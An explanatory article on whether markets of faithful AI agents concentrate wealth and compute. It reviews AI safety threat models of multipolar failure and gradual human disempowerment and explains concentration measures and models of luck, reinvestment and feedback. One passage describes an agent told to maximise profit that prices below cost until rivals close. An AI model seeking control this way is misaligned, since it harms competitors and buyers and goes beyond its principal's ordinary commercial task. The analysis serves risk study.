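# Do markets of AI agents concentrate resources when no agent seeks power?

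## The question and how concentration is measured

AI agents are AI systems that act over many steps on someone's behalf, for example by bidding for work, setting prices, buying supplies or trading. An agent's principal is the person or firm it works for, and the principal usually keeps what the agent earns. Many agents now share markets or draw on the same limited computing capacity ("compute"). Concentration is the degree to which a few participants hold most of a resource such as money, sales, jobs or compute. Economists have measured it for decades in industries that people run. AI safety researchers have a related worry that a population of AI systems, each doing only its own job, might produce an outcome that nobody chose, perhaps one in which a few holders have nearly everything.

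Suppose a hundred courier firms in one city each have an agent that watches an online job board, estimates what a delivery would cost and bids for it. Every agent follows its firm's instructions, reports honestly and keeps nothing for itself. In the first month, one firm happens to win a few more jobs than the others. Its owner buys a second van with the profit, so its agent can take jobs that the others have to decline, and customers see a longer list of reviews beside the firm's name. Meanwhile, the other agents copy the winning bids. Under these conditions, four firms could carry most of the city's parcels after a year, or the copying could wipe out the early lead and leave the hundred firms roughly level.

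### What "no agent seeks power" rules out

The condition that no agent seeks power means that no agent has control as a goal. No courier agent tries to own the market for the sake of owning it, works to ruin a rival, or stockpiles money and compute beyond what its deliveries need. Agents can still seek profit, reinvest, and copy whatever works, because a competent agent with an ordinary commercial job would do all of that.

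It is less clear whether an agent seeks power when control is profitable. An agent told only to maximise profit over five years might bid below cost until the other firms close, then raise its prices. This agent seeks control, though only as a means to profit, so the case falls outside the condition that no agent seeks power. From the outside, the agent is hard to distinguish from an efficient firm that charges low prices. A case also falls outside the condition if an owner tells an agent to take over the city, because control is then part of its task.

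Market rules can also give an agent authority. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents built on GPT and DeepSeek models interacted over scarce access to work, without any prescribed social or economic strategy. When the rules let an elected agent allocate that access, economic differences among the agents grew, but allocation failed less often and long periods of exclusion became rarer.

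### The concern in AI safety

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting one AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that this focus is too narrow. They argued that success with one human and one system would soon lead to many of each, because outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, its makers could profit by selling copies, and other research groups would reproduce it. They called the result "multi/multi delegation", and the hundred couriers are a small example of it. As a historical analogy, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attributed to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

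In Critch and Krueger's economic scenario, autonomous corporations enter finance, supply-chain management and manufacturing, perhaps because idealistic founders want more transparency or efficiency. Others move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If such firms can sustain and expand an economy without people, people lose the leverage they had over it through trade, and no single human decision-maker is responsible for the result. Critch and Krueger presented this as something to guard against, not as a prediction. Critch returned to the theme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or automated agency causing it.

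Markets of AI agents can concentrate wealth even when every agent is faithful, because a faithful agent enriches only its own principal. For example, one courier could become very rich in a market where a hundred courier agents are all perfectly loyal. Faithfulness is a much weaker objection to concentration than to the extinction stories, where it has some force because an automated firm that is faithful to its shareholders should hand its profits over to them, and it is hard to see at what point they lose.

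Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that capable agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even when each is aligned with its principal and their objectives are almost the same. They also discuss a mechanism that could concentrate resources. AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems because these are more available, respond faster or cost less. As connections shift toward the preferred partners, some systems may become more central than anyone intended, and resources or power may become unequally distributed.

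Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that a group of agents might behave as if it sought power although no member does, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build. This possibility complicates the phrase "no agent seeks power". They call their discussion of such group-level goals quite speculative, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

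Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking". In their economic argument, firms serve people largely because people earn and spend: about 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems could do most of the work more cheaply, firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind, workers would lose their income, and firms would serve whoever still had money. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. The paper argues that all of this can happen while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

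People can lose influence over an economy without its resources becoming concentrated. A thousand AI-run firms of equal size would form a very unconcentrated economy, and people might still have no say in it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power that gathers in a small group of humans from power that passes to AI systems. Their scenario also relies on an assumption that the courier example does not need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, places theirs among accounts that explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

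These arguments are mostly about mechanisms. Testing whether resources in a given market of agents are becoming concentrated among a few holders requires a measure of concentration.

### Three measures

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. Take every pair of agents, average the gap between what the two hold, and divide by twice the average holding. For *n* agents with holdings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *x̄*, counting each pair in both orders,

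G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The result is 0 when all agents hold the same amount. When one agent holds everything, it is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.9 for ten agents and gets close to 1 in a large population.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares, so large shares count more than proportionally. A monopoly scores 1 when shares are written as fractions, and 10,000 when they are written as percentages, as US competition authorities do. The US Department of Justice's explainer *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which has an HHI of 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. The agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 0.10 and 0.18 and highly concentrated above 0.18. Under *Guideline 1* of the department's 2023 merger guidelines, they look at both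 the HHI and how much a merger would raise it.

The top-four share needs no formula beyond addition: it is the combined share of the four largest participants.

Suppose ten agents divide a market, one with 55% of sales and nine with 5% each. The large agent's share differs from each small agent's by 0.50, and the small agents' shares are equal. The double sum therefore has 18 nonzero terms of 0.50 and comes to 9. Dividing by 2 × 10² × 0.1 = 20 gives a Gini of 0.45. The HHI is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.

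Now suppose one firm owns the largest agent and four of the small ones, and each of the other five agents has a separate owner. Each agent's sales stay the same, but the firm has 75% of all sales, and the HHI by owner is 0.75² + 5 × 0.05² = 0.575.

| Market | Gini | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal agents | 0 | 0.10 | 40% |
| One agent with 55%, nine with 5% each | 0.45 | 0.325 | 70% |
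| The same market, counted by owner | 0.58 | 0.575 | 90% |
| 1,000 agents: 100 hold 1% each, 900 hold nothing | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Two sellers with half each | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

The last two rows show how far the measures can diverge. When 100 of 1,000 agents hold 1% each, the Gini is close to its maximum, but the HHI is tiny because no seller is large enough to matter much. With two equal sellers, the Gini is zero even though a buyer who leaves one can only switch to the other.

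The 900 agents that hold nothing raise the Gini but add nothing to the HHI. Removing them lowers the Gini from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the HHI at 0.01. This is a particular problem in markets of agents, because anyone can start idle copies of an agent cheaply and agents that run out of money may vanish from the data. A Gini that falls as bankrupt agents leave is not evidence that the market has become more equal.

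In small experiments, the HHI can be high even when all participants have equal shares. Among *n* equal participants it is 1/*n*, so five equal agents start at 0.20, already above the American threshold for high concentration. The rise above 1/*n* is therefore more informative than the HHI itself. The result also depends on the period the shares cover. If ten agents take turns holding 55% of sales for a month, while the other nine hold 5% each, the HHI is 0.325 every month. Over the ten months all ten have sold the same amount, so the HHI is 0.10.

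### Four places to look

In the courier market, concentration among agents is how unevenly the hundred agents share the jobs. A simulation can track this easily, but this concentration may mean little on its own because the agents usually keep nothing.

Concentration among principals concerns who ends up with the earnings, and it can differ greatly from concentration among agents. If a single firm runs a hundred agents, each with 1% of the jobs, the HHI is 0.01 by agent and 1 by principal. Differences in agents' capability can also make principals unequal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose when they negotiate with more capable ones, and warns that richer principals might come to dominate poorer ones this way. Hammond and colleagues add that the gap could widen where a model performs better the more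 computation it spends on a request, because paying more then directly buys a better agent.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts more broadly that once many principals can fully analyse public information, the remaining barrier to profiting from it will be the capital to act on it, which favours those with more money. The paper leaves open when larger hedge funds or technology companies have historically beaten smaller ones.

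Agents are also buyers, and concentration can appear among the sellers they choose. If all hundred courier agents hire vans from the same company, that company gets all their business while the couriers themselves remain equal. Business could also concentrate among the couriers if customers' shopping agents all chose the same one. But delegating to agents could also reduce existing concentration. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, agents could do a great deal to reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

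All of them depend on the companies that supply the models. Hammond and colleagues think it likely, if current trends continue, that a small number of similar models will power many agents, because only well-resourced developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. A hundred equal couriers with a hundred different owners might then all pay one developer. They might also all choose the same van-hire company, since agents that run on the same model tend to make similar judgments. Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on the same or similar models a monoculture, and it can turn concentration among model suppliers into concentration among sellers.

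### Concentration and high prices

Concentration at each of these levels is distinct from high prices. Ten couriers with equal shares have an HHI of only 0.10, but they could all still charge double, for instance through tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement. A courier with 90% of the jobs may have won them by being the cheapest, and may have to keep its prices low if new firms can enter easily.

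In ordinary industries, concentration can occur with or without high prices. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, found that concentration in US industries during the 1990s coincided with tougher price competition and rising productivity among the leading firms. After 2000 it coincided with higher prices, lower investment and weaker productivity growth. Concentration figures alone would not show which period was better for buyers.

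Profit margins can also change independently of prices. Carlton (2020), in *Some Observations on Claims That Rising Market Power Is Responsible for U.S. Economy Ills*, cites the economist Harold Demsetz's 1973 point that concentration can rise because efficient firms expand. Carlton adds that recent productivity gains seem to have led to higher margins over cost, but not to higher prices. For example, a courier who cuts the cost of a delivery from $8 to $6 and still charges $10 doubles the margin from $2 to $4.

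Eeckhout (2020), in a review of Philippon's book *The Great Reversal*, argued that using concentration indices to measure market power, meaning a seller's ability to hold prices above the competitive level, can be misleading or even erroneous. Chad Syverson's *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Brookings, 2019) also singled out using concentration to measure competition as an issue that needs special attention. A writer in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, treats concentration more modestly, as an indicator of the potential for harm, which seems about right for markets of agents. An experiment needs to report both market shares and prices to show who made the sales and what the buyers paid.

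## Theory: how chance and reinvestment make equal agents unequal

If the hundred courier firms start with the same money, the same vans and equally good agents, chance alone will make them unequal. How unequal they become depends mostly on what happens to the lucky firms' gains.

### Multiplicative growth

Each courier agent starts with $1,000 and invests everything it holds in every round. Its return is random, typically a gain or loss of around 10%, and no agent has better odds than another. Growth is multiplicative because each round's gain or loss is a percentage of what the agent already holds. An agent that gains 10% twice has $1,210, and one that loses 10% twice has $810. In the third round, a 10% gain is worth $121 to the first agent and $81 to the second.

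The French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a model of this kind in 1931 to explain why company sizes differ so much. *Scaling behavior in economics* lists its assumptions, none of which favours large companies: a company's growth rate does not depend on its size, its successive growth rates are uncorrelated, and companies do not interact.

To see why the agents still drift apart, take logarithms. If *r* is the logarithm of each round's growth factor, an agent's wealth after *t* rounds satisfies

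ln *W*ₜ = ln *W*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ.

The variances of independent random numbers add up. If each *r* has standard deviation σ, the variance of log wealth is therefore σ²*t*, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After many rounds the sum roughly follows a normal distribution, so wealth itself follows a log-normal one, with many small holders and a long tail of large ones. For agents that start equal, Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak (2018), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality*, give the Gini coefficient as

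G = erf(σ√*t* / 2),

where erf, the error function, comes from the normal distribution and rises from 0 toward 1. For σ = 0.1 and a large population, the log-normal distribution gives these values:

| Rounds | Gini | Share of the richest 1% | Median holding, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 3% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 9% | 61% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 37% | 14% |
| 900 | 0.97 | 75% | 1% |

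The average return does not appear in the formula, because growth that all agents share leaves their relative holdings unchanged. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, found that wealth concentrates in growing, stagnant and shrinking economies alike. They simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs with equal talent, equal starting capital and an average return of 5% a year. When returns varied a lot, the richest 1% went from holding 40% of all wealth to 90% in a century. In the formula of *Inequality and Mobility in a Minimal Model for Evolving Income Distributions* (2025), the initial variance of log income is added to the variance that accumulates later, so inequality at the start only puts the process further along.

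The Gini can be high well before one agent has nearly everything. Peters and Adamou (2018) estimated in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* that the luckiest of *N* agents begins to dominate the total at *t* = 2 ln *N* / σ². For a hundred agents and σ = 0.1, that is about 921 rounds, long after the Gini has passed 0.8.

Their paper also connects this process to the HHI. If μ is the average return per round, the logarithm of the agents' combined wealth grows at an expected rate of μ − (σ²/2) × HHI. The second term is close to zero for a hundred equal agents, because one agent's bad round barely affects the total, and it is largest when a single agent owns everything. With σ = 0.1, it slows growth by at most half a percentage point per round, but concentration by luck brings no gain in efficiency to offset this.

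A human investor who makes one large decision a year would need 400 years to complete 400 rounds. An agent that makes forty trades a day needs ten days, provided that each trade risks the same share of its money as one of the investor's decisions. This condition matters because the Gini depends on the total variance, σ²*t*, and splitting one large trade into many small ones need not raise it. With σ = 0.01 per trade, the Gini takes 40,000 trades to reach 0.84, or forty days at a thousand trades a day. Predicting how quickly agents will become unequal therefore requires knowing both how often they trade and how much each trade can change an agent's balance.

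Real companies follow Gibrat's law only roughly. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* notes that the growth rates of larger companies fluctuate less, which should slow the spread in size among the largest companies. A courier with fifty vans, for example, has steadier results than a courier with one. However, *Scaling behavior in economics* cites a finding that average growth rises slightly with size.

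### Fair trades that end with one owner

Agents in the yard-sale model gain or lose wealth only by trading with each other, whereas Gibrat's agents never interact. In each trade, two agents are chosen at random, and one overpays a little by mistake. The overpayment is a fraction of the *poorer* agent's wealth, since few traders stake more than they have, and each agent is equally likely to gain. The total amount of money stays fixed, and each agent's expected gain from any trade is zero.

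The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced the model in 2002, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy*, and simulated it with 1,000 agents. After 15 million trades, or about 30,000 per agent, more than 99% of the agents had no money left. An agent with no money can never win any back, because the stake in any trade with it would be zero.

Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, gave a short proof that one agent always ends up with everything. Let two agents hold shares *a* and *b* of all the money, and let the stake be *s*. After the trade they hold either *a* + *s* and *b* − *s*, or *a* − *s* and *b* + *s*, with equal probability. Averaged over the two cases, the sum of their squared shares is

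*a*² + *b*² + 2*s*².

Each trade therefore raises the expected sum of squared shares, which is the HHI, by 2*s*². But the HHI cannot exceed 1, so the stakes must eventually shrink to nothing. That can happen only if every possible pair of traders includes an agent with almost no money, so one agent must end up with almost all the money. An agent's chance of being that owner equals its starting share, so each of a hundred equal agents has a 1% chance. Börgers and Greengard show that this chance stays the same even if some agents are cautious and always stake less than others.

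Fair bets can ruin nearly everybody. For example, if an agent with $100 trades twice with much richer agents and stakes 20% of its money each time, it ends with $144, $96, $96 or $64, each equally likely. The average is $100, so the bets are fair, but three of the four outcomes leave the agent poorer. Over many trades, a few poor agents win enough to keep the average at $100, while most keep getting poorer. A rich agent in the same trades risks only a tiny fraction of its wealth, so it can survive a much longer run of losses.

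One agent can still end up with all the wealth when the odds slightly favour the poorer agent in each trade. According to *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (2011), this happens whenever the average of ln(1 + κ) is negative, where κ is the poorer agent's percentage gain or loss in a trade. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) applies the same reasoning to trades that the poorer agent wins more than half the time. If each trade stakes 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, the poorer agent must win about 55% of trades to prevent this outcome. At 54%, it makes a profit on average, but one agent still ends up owning everything.

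Redistribution prevents this outcome. Suppose that after each trade all agents pay a small percentage of their wealth into a pot, which the market operator divides equally among them. As Börgers and Greengard point out, every agent then always has at least its share of the pot, so nobody can own everything, however low the rate. How much inequality remains is a separate matter. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, fitted the long-run Gini as

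G ≈ 1 / (1 + 2.3682 τ^0.5943),

where τ measures redistribution relative to the size of the bets. If agents stake 10% of the poorer side's wealth, a levy of 0.1% per trade corresponds to τ = 0.1 and a Gini of about 0.62. Equality gets expensive quickly: halving the Gini from 0.50 to 0.25 takes more than six times as much redistribution.

Boghosian and colleagues then raised the richer trader's chance of winning above one half, in proportion to the gap in wealth. In the courier market, this bonus might come from a fuel discount or better traffic data. They call the strength of the bonus ζ. If ζ is below τ, the strength of redistribution, wealth settles into a stable distribution and the largest holder's share becomes negligible in a large population. If ζ is above τ, one agent permanently holds a fraction 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth, which is half when ζ is twice τ. Simulations with 64 to 512 agents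 came close to this formula, and closer as the number of agents grew.

A bonus too small to notice in a few dozen trades can be enough to produce an oligarch. With 10% stakes and a levy of 0.1% per trade, the critical bonus gives a trader who is richer by one average holding a 50.5% chance of winning. At 51%, an oligarch with half of all wealth appears.

The form of the bonus also affects how suddenly wealth concentrates. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) contrasts this gradual transition with an earlier model, in which the richer side got a fixed edge regardless of the gap and the market jumped to a state where one agent held everything. The outcome also depends on who can trade with whom. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof that no single owner emerges in a broad class of models where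 agents trade only with their neighbours in a network. Instead, wealth collects locally, and no two wealthy agents are neighbours. Couriers who traded only with nearby firms would then produce many local winners. An online market that lets every agent trade with every other removes this protection against a single owner.

### When success attracts customers

Agents can also become unequal without reinvesting money, because past customers attract new ones. The standard model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In the courier market, the colours are firms and the balls are past customers, whose reviews the next customer reads.

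*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses a general version in which popularity can count for more or less than in the original urn. In the simplest case, a courier with *k* past customers attracts the next one with a probability proportional to *k*^β, where β sets the strength of the feedback.

When β is below 1, feedback is weaker than proportional, and the couriers' market shares become equal in the long run whatever the starting position, though this can take a very long time. For β between ½ and 1, the differences in share shrink in proportion to *n*^(β−1), where *n* is the number of customers so far. At β = 0.9, halving a gap takes about a thousand times as many customers as the market has already had, and the leader changes only a finite number of times. Someone who studied such a market for a year would probably conclude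 that the early leaders would stay ahead permanently.

When β is exactly 1, as in the original urn, market shares settle at random values. If two couriers start with one customer each, every final split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. If a hundred couriers start this way, they end with a Gini of about 0.5 but an HHI of about 0.02, so the market is quite unequal but not concentrated. If the hundred couriers start with ten customers each, the first few random choices change market shares less, and the final Gini is about 0.18.

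When β is above 1, one courier eventually gets every new customer. Suppose β = 2 and two couriers have one customer each. Whoever wins the next customer leads by two to one and has a four-in-five chance of winning the one after that. If it keeps winning, its chances rise to nine in ten and then sixteen in seventeen. The first winner has about a 54% chance of getting every later customer too. A result that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review implies that even in a market that already has 1,200 customers, a lead of 610 to 590 gives the leader roughly an 84% chance of becoming the monopolist.

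The economist W. Brian Arthur reached a similar conclusion by modelling why customers choose as they do. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Half prefer one and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose customers are evenly split between couriers A and B, each valuing their preferred courier's service at $2 more than the other's, and each past customer makes a courier worth ten cents more to the next. While the couriers are close, customers follow their own taste and the lead rises and falls at random. Once one courier is more than twenty customers ahead, the ten-cent gains outweigh the $2 preference, and everybody chooses the leader from then on. On average, the market reaches that point after a little over 400 customers.

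In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur stresses that the winning technology is not necessarily efficient and that standard taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. The 1983 paper also describes cases where both technologies survive, for example when the benefits of adoption run out and natural preferences can matter again. Reviews probably behave like this, since a customer learns much more from the tenth review than from the thousandth. Arthur's "constant returns" case differs from proportional feedback in the urn because his customers ignore popularity entirely, and the market ends up split evenly.

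Sociologists had described the same pattern in science. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Robert Merton recalls his earlier finding that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He uses the term "cumulative advantage" for the wider process by which early advantages in ability, position or resources bring further ones. The resulting gaps widen, he wrote, only "until dampened by countervailing processes".

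A steady arrival of newcomers can keep any one member from dominating, even when proportional feedback makes members very unequal. In Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's network model, known as preferential attachment, each new member links to existing members with a probability proportional to the links they already have. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* calculates that if every newcomer brings *m* links, the *k*-th member to arrive can expect about *m*√(*n*/*k*) links once there are *n* members. In a network of 10,000, the first member would have about a hundred times as many links as the latest, but only about 0.5% of the total, and this share keeps falling as the network grows.

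### Outside income

Gibrat's formula implies that the spread of wealth widens forever, which the economist Michał Kalecki considered unrealistic. According to *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*, Herbert Simon responded by combining Gibrat's law with a rule for what happens to the smallest firms (a boundary condition). The combination gives a stable distribution with a heavy tail, in which very large holders are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

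Steady outside income has this effect. Suppose each agent's wealth follows

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ*W*ₜ + *B*ₜ,

where *A* is the random growth factor and *B* is income that does not depend on wealth, such as an allowance from the principal. Mathematicians call this a Kesten process, after Harry Kesten, who analysed it in 1973. If the average of ln *A* is negative, a typical agent's capital shrinks when left alone. Income then lifts the poorest agents off the bottom, while the richest tend to slide back unless they stay lucky. *Speculation and Power Law* (2016) states the theorem: under mild conditions the distribution of wealth converges to a single stable form, whatever the starting point. If *A* also sometimes exceeds 1, the probability of holding more than *w* falls off as *w*^(−α), where α solves E[*A*^α] = 1.

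For log-normal growth factors, the derivation in *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) leads to α = −2*v*/σ², where *v* is the average of ln *A*. With σ = 0.1 and a typical loss of 1% per round, α is 2, so among the rich, doubling a wealth threshold cuts the number of agents above it to a quarter. If the typical loss is 0.25%, α falls to 0.5. The distribution is still stable, but its tail is so heavy that the average is infinite in theory, and in any actual population the largest holder may have a large share of the total.

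The size of the income has no effect on α. If every agent's allowance doubles, every holding eventually doubles too, so the long-run Gini and HHI don't change. A principal or platform that wants less inequality would have to change the growth factor by taking a percentage of what agents hold. A floor under agents' wealth produces the same kind of tail as added income, according to *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*.

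A fixed allowance can't stabilise the distribution of wealth if agents' capital typically grows. The average of ln *A* is then positive, income becomes trivial next to accumulated wealth, and log wealth spreads without limit, as *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* (2021) explains. This is more likely for successful commercial agents that keep their profits. Payments must grow with the market to stabilise it. Burda and colleagues get a stable heavy-tailed distribution of relative wealth from a percentage tax whose proceeds are shared equally among everyone.

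### When agents do not keep what they win

In all the models of money so far, agents keep their winnings and put them at risk again. Fargione and colleagues state that their entrepreneurs reinvest all their capital income and live on their wages. They note that wages should not concentrate wealth in the same way, because wages do not grow exponentially. Many AI agents are more like wage earners, since their earnings go to the principal.

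Reinvestment makes equal agents much more unequal than they would be if they paid out their profits. Suppose each courier agent starts every round with $1,000, earns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and hands the profit or loss to its owner. After 100 rounds, an owner has received $5,000 on average with a standard deviation of $1,000, so the Gini for owners' earnings is about 0.11. After 400 rounds it falls to about 0.06, because good and bad rounds average out and earnings become more equal. With reinvestment, the same luck gives a Gini of 0.52 after 100 rounds and 0.84 after 400.

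A fixed budget that the owner restores at intervals has an intermediate effect on inequality. If all agents return to the same balance every 25 rounds, the Gini coefficient of their balances rises to about 0.28 and drops back to zero each time. Some computing markets give agents new credits each period, which may act as a reset if unused credits expire or as steady income if they carry over.

Wealth can still concentrate when agents hand their profits to their owners, because the owners can reinvest them. A courier who buys a second van with the profit compounds it just as an agent with its own account would, and the concentration then appears among owners. An experiment that resets every agent's budget cannot detect this. Resetting budgets also leaves reviews, customer lists and search rankings in place, so an agent that starts each day with the same $1,000 can still be in a Pólya urn process,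 where past sales make future sales more likely.

Another assumption is that agents' luck is independent. Fargione and colleagues let the whole economy boom and slump from year to year, and wealth concentrated as before, because a shock that hits everyone equally doesn't change anyone's share. If a monoculture leads many agents to make the same bets, their luck differs less and their wealth diverges more slowly. With a correlation of 0.75 between their returns, reaching a given Gini coefficient takes four times as many rounds as it would with independent returns.

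Entry and exit can slow concentration or speed it up. Replacing each bankrupt agent with a new one that holds a standard stake sets a lower limit on holdings, and can stabilise the distribution if capital typically shrinks. Letting bankrupt agents disappear, as in Chakraborti's simulation, leaves the winners with less and less competition. In the simulations by Fargione and colleagues, dividing estates between two heirs barely slowed concentration, and newcomers with little money sped it up. Newcomers with the average holding slowed it slightly but did not stop it. Such newcomers would have to arrive much richer than most existing agents, because after 400 rounds at σ = 0.1 the average holding is about seven times the median.

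## Theory: how small advantages grow and what stops them

Luck can leave a hundred equally good courier agents with unequal resources, but real agents also differ in their traffic data, speed, budgets and the strength of their underlying models. An advantage in any of these helps an agent in every round, whereas luck helps it in some rounds and hurts it in others.

### Betting in a shared pool

The effect of better information is easiest to calculate in a betting pool. Every evening, the courier agents bet on whether the north or the south of the city will send more parcels the next day. All the stakes go into one pool, without a fee, and the agents that backed the right side share it in proportion to what they staked on that side.

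Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much such an agent should bet. He considered a gambler who gets tips over an unreliable wire. If the tips are right 60% of the time and the odds are even, staking everything on each tip gives the highest expected winnings, but a gambler who keeps doing it is certain to go broke. Staking 20% each time makes the money grow fastest in the long run, and the growth rate then equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. Betting everything but splitting it 60–40 between the two sides has the same effect, because the smaller bet cancels part of the larger one. In a pool, each agent can therefore bet all its money, divided according to how likely it thinks each outcome is.

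Suppose agents A and B put fractions *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ of their money on outcome *s*, and a fraction *p*ₛ of the whole pool is on it. If *s* happens, A's money changes by a factor of *a*ₛ/*p*ₛ and B's by *b*ₛ/*p*ₛ. Dividing one by the other removes *p*ₛ, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's changes by a factor of *a*ₛ/*b*ₛ, whatever the other agents do. If *q*ₛ is the true probability of *s*, the logarithm of that ratio grows on average by

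Σₛ *q*ₛ ln(*a*ₛ/*b*ₛ) = D(*q*, *b*) − D(*q*, *a*)

per round. Here D(*q*, *a*) = Σₛ *q*ₛ ln(*q*ₛ/*a*ₛ) is the relative entropy, which measures how far an agent's forecast is from the truth and is zero for a perfect forecast. The gap in growth rates thus equals the gap in information, as Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025).

The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. The result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the north wins 60% of the time, an agent that puts the chance at 60% gains about 0.01 nats per round on one that puts it at 53%. This raises its relative wealth by about 1% per round. After 500 rounds, its relative wealth has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the two agents started with equal wealth and are the only ones in the pool, the better informed one now has 99.3% of the money.

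These figures describe a typical run, and a single round can move the ratio by 15% in favor of the worse informed agent. After 100 rounds, that agent is still ahead about 24% of the time, so it is hard to tell skill from luck at that point. The share falls to about 6% after 500 rounds and about 1% after 1,000.

The leader's gains slow as it grows. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that the odds in such a pool are an average of the agents' forecasts, weighted by wealth. When the leader holds half the money, its own forecast therefore makes up half the weight in the odds it bets against, and it grows only about a quarter as fast as it did when it was tiny. Its rivals still fall behind it at the same rate as before.

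Concentration through skill, unlike concentration through luck, makes the odds more accurate, because money moves to the best forecaster. But if one agent always overestimates demand and another underestimates it by the same amount, their average is right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market loses the benefit of this averaging when only the most accurate agent is left.

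### When the best informed do not take over

Economists call this process market selection. Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that a trader eventually controls all the wealth if its rule gives its market share a higher expected growth rate than any other trader's rule does. They explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that this growth rate depends on saving as well as forecasting. If an owner withdraws 1% of an agent's capital each round, the agent's growth rate falls by about 0.01 nats per round, which cancels the whole advantage in the example above.

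Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, modeled traders who choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets. In these economies, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive, so bolder traders have no lasting advantage over cautious ones with the same patience and beliefs. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, observed market selection among agents built on a language model.

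The result depends heavily on the market being complete, meaning that traders can in effect bet on every possible outcome separately. In an incomplete market, an agent may know something valuable and have no way to bet on it. Blume and Easley also describe a less obvious way for an agent with accurate beliefs to lose out. Suppose some couriers are far too optimistic about demand and bid up the price of vans. A sensible courier sees that vans are overpriced, so it buys fewer and pays out more of its profit to its owner. This is the right decision for the owner, but the optimists reinvest more and can take over the market.

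Delivery work is a very incomplete market, because no courier can buy a contract that pays out only if it rains on a match day in the east of the city. The theorems fit automated trading much better, though no real exchange is complete either. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) compares how well traders with different beliefs are served by complete markets and by markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs.

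Even in the simple pool, a badly informed agent can protect itself by spreading its money in the same proportions as the whole pool. It then gets back exactly what it staked, whatever the outcome. Such agents lose their money only if they bet on their own forecasts instead. In practice, an agent would have to guess the final proportions, and fees would slowly reduce its money. Blume and Easley's survey describes a related result by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if prices reveal everything traders know, knowing more gives a trader no advantage.

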